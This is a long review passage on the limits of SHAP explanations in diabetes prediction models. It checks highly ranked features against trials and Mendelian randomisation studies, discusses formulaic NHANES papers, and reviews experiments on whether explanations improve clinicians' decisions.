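Prediction isn't enough for choosing a treatment, because the patients at highest risk aren't always those who would benefit most. Estimating the benefit means comparing each patient's risk with and without the treatment, which is a causal question. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes how some researchers model that difference and then use SHAP to see which features the estimate depends on. These SHAP values can be no more reliable than the adjustment for confounders used to estimate the benefit.

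## Highly ranked features compared with trials and genetic studies

For a few of the features that diabetes models rank highly, randomized trials or genetic studies provide better evidence about causes than a ranking can. In the trials, researchers changed the feature in a randomly chosen group of people and counted new cases of diabetes. In the genetic studies, they compared people whose genes make the feature slightly higher or lower.

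### Randomised trials and Mendelian randomisation

Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Confounders therefore can't easily explain a later difference between the groups. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a US trial, the average BMI at the start was 34.2 in the placebo group and 33.9 in both treatment groups, and the share of people with a family history of diabetes was 70.1%, 68.3% and 69.8% in the three groups. But trials are expensive and slow, and researchers can assign people to a drug or a diet but not directly to a BMI. The treatment may also change several features at once.

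Mendelian randomisation uses inherited variants as a natural experiment. Parents pass on their gene variants more or less at random, and some variants make people slightly heavier all their lives. Suppose carriers of one variant have a BMI 0.4 higher than non-carriers and 9% higher odds of diabetes. This implies that each extra BMI unit multiplies the odds by 1.09^(1/0.4), or about 1.24. Diabetes can't change a person's genes, which rules out reverse causation. The method fails if the variant also affects diabetes by another route, such as reducing insulin production. Researchers therefore combine many variants and check whether they give similar answers.

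### Body weight

BMI ranked fourth in the BRFSS survey and second, after glucose, in the Pima data that Syed and colleagues analysed. The Diabetes Prevention Program enrolled 3,234 people with raised blood glucose that was still below the diabetic range. Knowler, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2002), in *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes with Lifestyle Intervention*, describe its three groups. One took placebo tablets, one took the glucose-lowering drug metformin, and one followed an intensive programme that aimed for a 7% weight loss and 150 minutes of exercise a week. The average follow-up was 2.8 years:

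| | Placebo | Metformin | Lifestyle programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight loss | 0.1 kg | 2.1 kg | 5.6 kg |
| New cases per 100 people per year | 11.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Estimated share with diabetes after three years | 28.9% | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Reduction compared with placebo (95% interval) | | 31% (17–43%) | 58% (48–66%) |
| People treated for three years to prevent one case | | 13.9 | 6.9 |

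A Finnish trial of 522 obese adults also found a 58% reduction, according to the review *Antihypertensive therapy, new-onset diabetes, and cardiovascular disease*.

The American result is strong evidence that the programme works but weaker evidence about the effect of BMI alone. People in the lifestyle group also exercised more, cut their daily intake by 450 kcal (249 in the placebo group) and got a smaller share of their calories from fat. *Determinants of weight outcomes in type 2 diabetes prevention intervention* cites an estimate that each kilogram lost lowers diabetes risk by 16%. At that rate, the 5.5 kg difference between the lifestyle and placebo groups would lower it by 62%, enough to explain the whole effect. But the trial did not randomly assign people in the programme to lose different amounts of weight, and those who lost the most may also have exercised the most.

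Genetic studies can examine weight separately. *Homogeneity in the association of body mass index with type 2 diabetes* (Wainberg, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) used 57 genetic variants linked to BMI in 287,394 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each extra BMI unit multiplied the odds of diabetes by 1.25 among obese people (95% interval 1.20 to 1.31), 1.36 among overweight people (1.28 to 1.45), and 1.31 among people with a BMI below 25 (1.11 to 1.53).

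For the average trial participant, 5.5 kg is about two BMI units, which allows a rough comparison. The genetic estimate for obese people implies 36% lower odds of diabetes for that change, while the trial's three-year figures correspond to 59% lower odds. Diet and exercise may also lower risk in ways other than weight loss, which could explain part of the gap. The two studies also covered different people, and a small genetic difference in BMI over a lifetime may not have the same effect as losing weight at 50. Both studies support the conclusion that weight is a cause of diabetes, which the BRFSS ranking alone couldn't establish.

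The trial also gives reason for caution about glucose, which is usually the top feature in models that include it. Average fasting glucose fell by a similar amount in the metformin and lifestyle groups during the first year, so a model based on fasting glucose alone would have lowered both groups' scores about equally. Yet the lifestyle group developed 39% fewer cases than the metformin group (24% to 51%), so the way a patient's glucose was lowered mattered as well as the amount.

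The benefits shrank over time but did not disappear. In *Long-term effects and effect heterogeneity of lifestyle and metformin interventions* (Knowler, Doherty and colleagues, 2025), the rate of diabetes over about 21 years was 24% lower (15% to 32%) in the original lifestyle group than in the placebo group, and 17% lower (7% to 26%) in the metformin group. Most of the benefit came in the first three years. After that, the researchers offered everyone lifestyle classes, which probably narrowed the difference.

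### Blood pressure

High blood pressure ranked second in BRFSS. Earlier cohort studies had conflicting results on whether it predicts diabetes. Two studies that followed about 18,000 people in total found no link, while a meta-analysis of about 4.7 million people found a 77% higher risk for each additional 20 mm Hg of systolic pressure, the upper number in a reading.

*Blood pressure lowering and risk of new-onset type 2 diabetes* (Nazarzadeh, Bidel and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 145,939 people from 19 randomised trials of blood-pressure drugs. None had known diabetes at the start, and 9,883 developed it over a median of 4.5 years. Lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg reduced the risk by 11%. The hazard ratio was 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95), meaning that the treated group developed diabetes at 89% of the comparison group's rate.

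The trial result is close to what would be expected from the large meta-analysis. A 77% higher risk per 20 mm Hg is equivalent to about 15% per 5 mm Hg, or a 13% lower risk for a 5 mm Hg fall. Inherited variants that lower systolic pressure were associated with almost the same reduction in risk as in the trials, with a relative risk of 0.88 per 5 mm Hg (0.84 to 0.92).

The choice of drug matters more than the average suggests. Nazarzadeh and colleagues also compared the five main classes with placebo, this time counting everything a drug does and not only its effect on blood pressure:

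| Drug class | Relative risk of new diabetes (95% interval) | Share of evidence from direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors | 0.84 (0.76–0.93) | 59% |
| Angiotensin II receptor blockers | 0.84 (0.76–0.92) | 60% |
| Calcium channel blockers | 1.02 (0.92–1.13) | 11% |
| Thiazide diuretics | 1.20 (1.07–1.35) | 2% |
| Beta blockers | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 0% |

The last column shows the share of each estimate that comes from trials comparing the class directly with placebo. The rest comes from indirect comparisons through other drugs, which supply the entire estimate for beta blockers. The genetic analysis supports the direction of the results for every class except thiazides, for which there was too little data.

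All five classes lower blood pressure, but two raise the risk of diabetes, two reduce it and one leaves it unchanged. Nazarzadeh and colleagues attribute these differences to the drugs' other effects. The 11% is therefore somewhat uncertain, because part of it could come from the other effects of the two classes that reduce the risk.

A model that uses a blood-pressure reading lowers a patient's score by the same amount whichever drug brought the reading down. A doctor who acted on the SHAP value alone could prescribe a beta blocker that lowers the score but raises the patient's risk of diabetes. The BRFSS feature is even cruder because it is a yes-or-no answer about high blood pressure, which groups together people on every kind of drug and people on none.

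The number of cases prevented also depends on the patient's starting risk. In the comparison groups of these trials, about 16 in every 1,000 people developed diabetes each year, so an 11% reduction prevents about two cases per 1,000 people a year. The lifestyle programme prevented 62 because its effect was larger and its participants started with a much higher risk.

### Vitamin D

NHANES includes vitamin D levels, but the Pima data and BRFSS do not. *A Review of the Potential Benefits of Increasing Vitamin D Status* cites a meta-analysis of nine observational studies with 28,258 people, in which those with low levels were 1.31 times as likely to develop diabetes (1.11 to 1.54). Adjusting for confounders reduced the ratio to 1.17 (1.03 to 1.33), which removed nearly half of the excess risk. Unmeasured confounders might account for some of the rest.

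*Vitamin D supplementation and prevention of type 2 diabetes* (Pittas, 2019) reports D2d, the largest of three prevention trials. The trial randomly assigned 2,423 people at high risk of diabetes to take 4,000 units of vitamin D or a placebo daily. The average blood level of vitamin D nearly doubled in the supplement group, from 27.7 to 54.3 ng/mL, and barely changed in the placebo group. After a median of 2.5 years, 293 people on vitamin D and 323 on placebo had developed diabetes. The hazard ratio was 0.88, but its confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.04 includes 1, so the trial couldn't rule out that the supplement has no effect.

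The two other trials, in Norway and Japan, had similar results. The review *Dysglycemia and Cardiometabolic Risk* lists their hazard ratios as 0.90 (0.69 to 1.18) and 0.87 (0.67 to 1.17). Each trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. EBSCO's *Vitamin D for Diabetes Prevention* explains that the researchers had planned the trials to detect a reduction of at least 25%.

Pittas (2023) combined the individual records of all 4,190 participants and found an adjusted hazard ratio for diabetes of 0.85 (0.75 to 0.96) with vitamin D. Diabetes developed in 22.7% of people on vitamin D and 25.0% of those on placebo (ACP Diabetes Monthly, 2023). AJMC's *Vitamin D linked to reduced diabetes risk in adults with prediabetes* reports a reduction of 3.3 percentage points over three years, which means treating about 30 people to prevent one case. With the lifestyle programme, it took about seven.

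Vitamin D supplements may not help people with normal glucose. A meta-analysis of six trials, *Effects of Vitamin D Supplementation on Glucose and Insulin Homeostasis*, covered 39,633 adults without diabetes and found a relative risk of diabetes of 1.01 (0.93 to 1.08). Its estimate for people with prediabetes was 0.83, in line with the pooled trials, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 1.20. Pittas objects that earlier meta-analyses relied on trials that were short, open to bias or designed for other purposes. Those flaws could hide a benefit, though people at low risk would gain little in absolute terms.

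According to *The cost-effectiveness of vitamin D supplementation*, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, recommended vitamin D in 2024 for adults with high-risk prediabetes. If a SHAP chart shows low vitamin D raising a healthy person's score, that is not evidence that the recommendation applies to them.

### Metformin, statins and blood fats

A model trained on medical records can associate metformin with a higher risk of diabetes because doctors tend to prescribe it to people whose glucose is already a concern. But in the Diabetes Prevention Program, which assigned treatment at random, metformin prevented almost a third of diabetes cases.

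Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to people at risk of heart disease. These people are often older and heavier, so statin use would predict diabetes even if the drugs had no effect on glucose. Placebo-controlled trials have also found that statins cause a small increase in new diagnoses. A positive SHAP value for statin use combines this effect with differences in who gets the prescription, and most of it probably reflects those differences. Stopping the drug would remove only the risk that it causes, and the patient would lose its protection against heart attacks.

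Low HDL cholesterol and high triglycerides (a type of blood fat) are common in people who go on to develop diabetes, but genetic studies have had mixed results on whether either causes it. Low HDL also predicts coronary artery disease, but Wainberg and colleagues note that Mendelian randomisation studies have ruled it out as a cause.

### Age and family history

Age and family history are strong predictors of diabetes, but trials cannot assign people an age or a family history. In the UK Biobank, 10.2% of obese people without a family history had diabetes, compared with 22.2% of obese people whose parent or sibling had it. Among people with a BMI below 25, the figures were 1.0% and 3.1%. Family history reflects both inherited risk and the habits and circumstances that families share.

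Such features can still help a doctor decide whom to treat. Wainberg and colleagues found that among obese people, one BMI unit changed the odds of diabetes by almost the same factor with a family history (1.21) as without one (1.24). The absolute benefit of losing weight is larger for people with a family history because their starting risk is higher. If these odds ratios are applied to the UK Biobank figures, a BMI one unit lower would reduce the share with diabetes from 22.2% to 19.1% in people with a family history (3.1 percentage points) and from 10.2% to 8.4% in those without one (1.8 points).

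Age can also guide treatment. The National Diabetes Education Program (2008) reports that the lifestyle programme reduced the risk by 71% in people aged 60 and over, compared with 58% overall, while metformin worked better in younger, heavier people. Knowler and colleagues caution that the trial wasn't large enough to test subgroups reliably. In the 21-year follow-up, the lifestyle programme prevented more cases among people who started with higher fasting glucose or HbA1c. At least for this treatment, some features that predict a high risk also identified people who benefited more.

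### How often a high rank matched a causal effect

The table puts the results for the features that people can change on one scale:

| Feature and change | Evidence | Change in new diabetes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, with diet and exercise | Trial, people with raised glucose | 58% lower (48–66%) |
| BMI, one unit lower | Genetic, obese people | 20% lower odds (17–24%) |
| Systolic pressure, 5 mm Hg lower | 19 drug trials | 11% lower (5–16%) |
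| Systolic pressure, 5 mm Hg lower | Genetic | 12% lower (8–16%) |
| Vitamin D supplement | Three trials, people with prediabetes | 15% lower (4–25%) |
| Vitamin D supplement | Six trials, adults without diabetes | 1% higher (7% lower to 8% higher) |
| Taking metformin | Trial, people with raised glucose | 31% lower (17–43%) |

Of the eight features discussed here, only weight and blood pressure are clearly worth changing. The case for vitamin D is weaker, because the benefit is small and may be limited to people with prediabetes. Metformin is associated with a higher risk of diabetes but lowers that risk. Statins cause a small part of the higher risk associated with them. The evidence on blood fats is unsettled, and nobody can change their age or family history.

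This section covers these eight features because good evidence exists for them or because they illustrate a problem, so "two in eight" is not an estimate of how often a highly ranked feature is a cause. Researchers mostly run large trials on features they already suspect are causes, so a less familiar feature halfway down a SHAP chart is probably less likely to be a cause than these were.

### Formulaic papers about single factors

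Many published health claims rest on a single association in a public dataset. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two databases and found 341 papers, published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024, that link one factor to one health condition in NHANES. The number published rose from about four a year up to 2021 to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that ready-made software and generative AI make such papers quick to produce, and that some come from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers.

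Suchak and colleagues tested the reliability of the results on depression, the condition with the most papers. Each of 28 papers had found a factor to be significantly associated with depression. But among many unrelated factors, about one in 20 will appear significant by chance. They corrected for this with the standard Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. With 28 tests, the 13th smallest p-value has to be below about 0.006 instead of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant. The vitamin D finding did not, as its p-value rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

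A finding that loses significance may still be true. But the 28 associations are only those that researchers published. If they tested others and discarded them, the correction should have been stricter.

The choice of survey years is another source of false findings. NHANES has diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Two papers linked diabetes to the same inflammation index, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020. Of 14 papers on that index, 10 used only some of the available years. Suchak and colleagues can't tell which teams chose their years after seeing the results, but unexplained choices leave that possibility open.

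Repetition can make a weak claim look well established. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) identified 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's combination of factor and outcome. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. Three of the papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more thorough analysis of NHANES had found that the association disappears after adjustment for diet quality and access to food, yet the three simpler papers had 15 times as many citations as the thorough one.

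In a later, broader count, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found nine, including NHANES, whose publications had risen well above the earlier trend. These nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. The counts include both sound and faulty papers, so the excess is a warning sign and not the number of faulty papers. BRFSS was not one of the 36 datasets.

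None of these counts measures how often SHAP rankings mislead. Suchak and colleagues excluded studies that analysed many factors together, as diabetes prediction models do. A model with 20 features accounts for some of the overlap between them, but researchers can still choose the survey years, the definition of diabetes and the algorithm after seeing the results, and a SHAP chart has no p-value to correct for these choices. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that after the problem became public, the publishers PLOS and Frontiers announced that they would no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone.

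### From a bend in a SHAP plot to a medical threshold

Some papers draw a medical cut-off from the shape of a SHAP plot. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted live births from 7,773 egg-retrieval cycles in fertility treatment. The woman's age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value, and the abstract reports "an inflection at 38–40 years". This inflection is where the model's score begins to change faster with age at one hospital. A doctor could easily mistake it for the age at which treatment should change, but a trial would be needed to show whether a different treatment helps at 38.

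A second kind of cut-off, the point where a feature's SHAP value changes from negative to positive, is even less reliable. The earlier model adds 0.05 to the score for each year of age and has no threshold, yet age would start to "raise the risk" at 40.2 or 54.9 years, depending on which group of Korean patients serves as the background.

Genetic data can directly test whether there is a BMI below which weight stops affecting diabetes risk. A SHAP plot would normally give a person with a BMI of 23 a negative value for BMI, which a reader might take to mean that their weight is already low enough. Wainberg and colleagues split the UK Biobank participants into 50 groups by BMI and found no significant difference between the groups in the effect of a BMI unit on the odds of diabetes (p = 0.6). A separate comparison found a smaller effect above a BMI of 35 than between 30 and 35. Neither result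 suggests such a threshold, although the absolute benefit of weight loss is small for a thin person.

Claims about treatment can go further than claims about thresholds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, predicted cognitive decline in a long-running observational study of volunteers and present SHAP attributions as support for "personalized interventions". Because the study was observational, its data can show who declined but not which intervention would have helped. The word "prototype" in the title fairly describes the tool's early stage of development.

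Algeffari and colleagues were more careful with their rankings for diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery, which they called hypothesis-generating. Wainberg and colleagues didn't use SHAP, but their wording is a good model. They show that diabetes is about ten times as common among obese people as among those with a BMI below 25, then warn readers not to conclude from this that everyone can lower their risk by losing weight, because income and social position are related to both weight and diabetes. They use genetic evidence to address that question. Its main weakness is that it measures lifelong differences in weight and may misjudge the effect of losing weight later. They state this in the abstract, so doctors who read only that will see it.

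## Whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions

An explanation can be stable, faithful to the model and free of causal claims without helping a doctor decide whether to order a blood test. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make when they see a model's predictions with and without explanations.

### Trust and warranted trust

Papers on diabetes models often present explanations as a way to increase doctors' trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. Trust is warranted when doctors follow the model's correct recommendations and override its incorrect ones, which *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) calls appropriate reliance.

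The simplest way to measure people's reliance on a program is by how much of its advice they take. Suppose a doctor plans to give 10 units of insulin, a program recommends 14, and the doctor settles on 13. The doctor has moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation, so the "weight of advice" is (13 − 10) / (14 − 10) = 0.75. This doesn't measure whether the change was a good one. Researchers can also ask people how much they trust the program or how confident they feel, but those feelings may not change their decisions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) cites a study of British general practitioners who saw a cancer risk score. Their inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but their decision switched only 3% of the time.

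To test whether people trust a model appropriately, a study must include cases where the model is wrong. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without written explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. At these rates, explanations raise the share of appropriate decisions from 63.9% to 67.2% if the AI is right in 80% of cases, but lower it from 46.0% to 45.1% if the AI is right in only 20%. Explanations can therefore improve the average result by making people follow more advice, without helping them recognise mistakes.

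Clinicians can follow many wrong predictions even when they have explanations. In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians used a model's predictions and three explanation tools, including SHAP, to decide whether COVID-19 patients should go to hospital. They followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only 50% were correct, so they followed a wrong prediction in at least 36% of cases. The thesis compared the tools only with one another, so its results don't show whether clinicians would have followed fewer predictions without explanations.

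### Explanations of a biased model

The best-known test on clinicians, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, concerned acute respiratory failure rather than diabetes. According to The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray the model had used.

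Some predictions came from a sound model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| AI predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) therefore concludes that explanations did not reduce the harm.

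*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes heat maps that correctly highlighted the irrelevant information behind the model's predictions, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see this evidence of bias and still lost accuracy, so faithful explanations alone didn't protect them.

The experiment is limited evidence about diabetes models. It used heat maps rather than SHAP charts, and clinicians answering an online survey may be less careful than they would be with a real patient. The confidence interval is also consistent with explanations having recovered up to about seven points.

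### Later experiments with physicians

Several later experiments also found that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, to have a low risk of bias. The study they considered most rigorous tested 118 people who weren't medical experts, and it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, not diagnoses.

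Experience may change how people respond to explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. The forms of help were a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map, and a plain-language explanation from a large language model, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

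The LLM's explanations increased lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Physicians resisted wrong explanations better, but correct explanations did not help them more than the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with LLM explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which helps if confidence determines when they ask a colleague or order another test.

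The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), who gave physicians written cases with different formats of LLM explanation. Physicians who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer (p = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the LLM's errors.

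The content of the explanation may account for part of the difference. A step-by-step argument makes medical claims that a doctor can check against the case, whereas a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model. A SHAP chart is closer to the heat map because it shows that BMI added 0.23 to the score but gives no medical reason that a doctor could dispute. However, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that doctors may rate an LLM's written reasoning highly even if it isn't how the LLM reached its answer.

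Physicians' reports about explanations can also differ from how they use them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases. Unsafe recommendations attracted more attention than safe ones, but the explanations beside unsafe recommendations attracted no more attention than those beside safe ones. Physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how long they looked at them.

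### SHAP charts with and without a written explanation

Barbu and colleagues summarise a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who decided on blood products before operations. Explanations in a format designed for clinicians scored higher on acceptance, trust and usability than SHAP charts alone. This is good evidence that SHAP charts alone are hard to use, but weaker evidence that the clinician-designed format improves decisions, because accepting more advice helps only when the advice is better than the doctor's own plan.

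Other studies found similar preferences. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated several ways of presenting SHAP values for a program that analyses clinical text. They rated charts of symptoms with a written summary as the most interpretable, and charts that scored individual words lower. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* tested chart and text explanations of a cancer risk model on members of the public and medical students, and found that format mattered more than content. These ratings can't show whether people understood an explanation better or just found it more persuasive.

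Interviews with cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggest why doctors like SHAP charts. Staff praised the bars and colours, and many said the top features matched their clinical experience. One clinician had expected a particular heart-failure blood test to matter most and was pleased to see it first. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation faithfully reflects how the model works. Another clinician did not know what a SHAP value is. Most found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation, but a clinician can recognise a long bar without knowing, for example, which background patients it is measured against.

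### Insulin doses and faulty explanations

The most relevant experiment with diabetes clinicians concerns treatment rather than risk prediction. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The program explains each dose with a version of Shapley values that also measures the contributions of pairs of features.

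Eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with more, chose doses for 40 cases. They did this first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers measured each choice against the dose that three specialists had agreed on:

| Help from the AI | Average error in units of insulin | Confidence from 1 to 10 |
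|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The total improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant and came mainly from the less experienced clinicians. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89, which isolates the effect of the explanation, was not significant. Average confidence was significantly higher with either kind of AI help than without AI, and it was highest with the explanation. The explanations seem to have made clinicians more confident in their doses, but it is unclear whether they improved the doses. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order.

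He and colleagues also tested incorrect explanations. For ten cases they kept the AI's dose but shuffled the contributions among the features, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior doctors. The *JAMA* experiment did the opposite, pairing correct explanations with a biased model. Part of the loss may come from doctors reasonably doubting a dose when the reasons given for it made no sense. The benefit score also combines accuracy with confidence, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse doses.

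A further problem is that the researchers wrote medical rules into the calculation of the explanations, for example to stop a rise in blood glucose from counting as a reason to lower the insulin dose. One patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 to 3 units, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The rules changed this combination from a reason for less insulin to a reason for more. With the rules, the share of explanation items that experts considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

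These ratings measure how plausible experts find the explanations. If the original explanation was only noisy, the rules may have improved it. But if the model really lowered the dose in response to the rise in glucose, the original explanation revealed a dangerous fault that the revised one hides, and a doctor would trust the model more for the wrong reason.

### Diabetes advice for patients and the public

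In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one of six kinds of support, such as a written explanation or the AI's confidence level.

The suggestions alone caused many errors. When the AI was wrong, participants changed 94 of their 203 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 19 of their 283 wrong answers. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers. Over all 2,160 answers, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, but the AI by itself was 77.5% accurate. Participants followed too many wrong suggestions and too few correct ones.

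The effect of the explanations is hard to determine from Chen, Luo and Sra's paper. They write in the abstract that written explanations improved accuracy. In the results, they list visual explanations both among the methods that worked (p = 0.018) and among those that didn't (p = 0.673). Each group had only 18 people, and every participant had already answered the question twice before seeing an explanation.

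In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) studied how 15 people, mostly with a science or technology background, used a type 2 diabetes risk tool. The tool showed a sample patient's risk and a waterfall chart of the factors behind it, and it recalculated the risk when users changed the age, weight or smoking status. Of the nine people whose ratings the researchers could compare, six understood the tool better than they thought they did.

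Even so, some participants couldn't tell whether the percentage meant having diabetes now or developing it later. Others lost trust when lowering the weight raised the predicted risk. One said they would trust the tool more if it did what they expected. That doubt may have been sensible, because the tool kept cholesterol fixed while the weight changed, which could have produced an unrealistic patient. But people who judge a model by their expectations will also trust a faulty model that happens to agree with them.

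*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) describes a dashboard tested with 11 healthcare experts, and then with 45 experts and 51 patients. Participants preferred explanations based on the patient's data, such as comparisons with reference values, to charts of feature importance. Several experts distrusted a chart of how far a patient's risk could fall because they didn't understand it.

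### How much of this evidence concerns diabetes prediction

There is little evidence that SHAP charts help clinicians use diabetes risk models. A study by He and colleagues tested doctors' decisions, but it used a program for insulin doses and included only eight clinicians. In a study by Samimi and colleagues, as described by Barbu and colleagues, 30 healthcare professionals used a chat-based interface for diabetes risk and reported understanding the model better. However, the researchers didn't compare the interface with a dashboard offering the same explanations. Barbu and colleagues made that comparison for heart disease with five participants. Both versions included SHAP, so their study can't show whether SHAP itself improved decisions.

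Some diabetes papers claim to increase trust without testing this adequately. In *Enhancing Clinical Trust in Diabetes Prediction*, Lemma, Wakjira and Degefa (2026) write that SHAP and what-if explanations together "significantly" enhance clinicians' perceived trust. Their abstract does not report the number of clinicians, a measure of trust or a statistical result. They also treat the high ranks of HbA1c, age and BMI as validating the model's integrity, although HbA1c is used to diagnose diabetes.

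Five clinicians from one institution rated Algeffari and colleagues' SHAP explanations of predicted diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery. Average scores on the seven questions ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The researchers describe this as a preliminary check of usability and warn against taking it as evidence of clinical benefit.

Stan and colleagues recommend that studies compare people's performance with and without explanations, using the same AI predictions in both cases. They want researchers to record whether users detect errors, accept good advice and reject bad advice, and how long they take. Such a study of a diabetes risk model would need enough wrong predictions to test whether doctors notice them. It could use FINDRISC as a comparison, to see whether a SHAP chart helps more than a score that doctors can add up themselves.

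### The case for validation over explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer "false hope" when applied to individual patients. The doctor has to decide what a heat map or feature ranking means, and people tend to choose a reason they already find sensible. An explanation can therefore reassure a doctor about a wrong prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend instead testing the model thoroughly on patients it wasn't trained on, including patients from other hospitals. Medicine already works this way with some drugs, such as paracetamol, which doctors rely on because trials have shown that it relieves pain, even though nobody fully understands how.

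Practical advice for doctors now often follows the same approach. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives doctors a checklist of seven questions for judging an AI tool:

1. Which medical decision would the tool affect?
2. Did the researchers study patients like mine?
3. What did the model predict, and how did they define it?
4. What did they compare it with?
5. How well does it perform on outcomes that matter?
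6. What happens when it is wrong?
7. Who is accountable when it fails?

None of these questions is about explaining a prediction. If a doctor asked them about the BRFSS model of Donmez and colleagues, the answer to the third would be that the label is a telephone respondent's memory of a diagnosis. From the answer to the sixth, the doctor would learn that the model misses 83% of the positive cases at its standard threshold. The SHAP ranking shows neither problem.

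Supporters of explanations reply that validation can miss problems an explanation would expose. If a new hospital's records contain the same fault as the old ones, the model will pass the test. Documented cases support this for three kinds of fault:

- Data errors: Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding*, used SHAP to track how much each feature contributed to a hospital model's errors over time. A spike in the feature for general anaesthesia revealed a temporary corruption of the hospital's data that nobody had noticed.
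- Leakage, in which the training data contain information about the answer that the model won't have in use: in a competition to detect breast cancer, patients' identification numbers strongly predicted the diagnosis. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue that an explanation would have made this obvious by listing the number as a reason. The discovery itself came before LIME and SHAP existed, so it also shows that careful analysts can find leakage without them.
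- Shortcuts: *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of recorded variables. A closer look revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. If a hospital changed how it arranged religious visits, the model could misjudge which patients were in danger.

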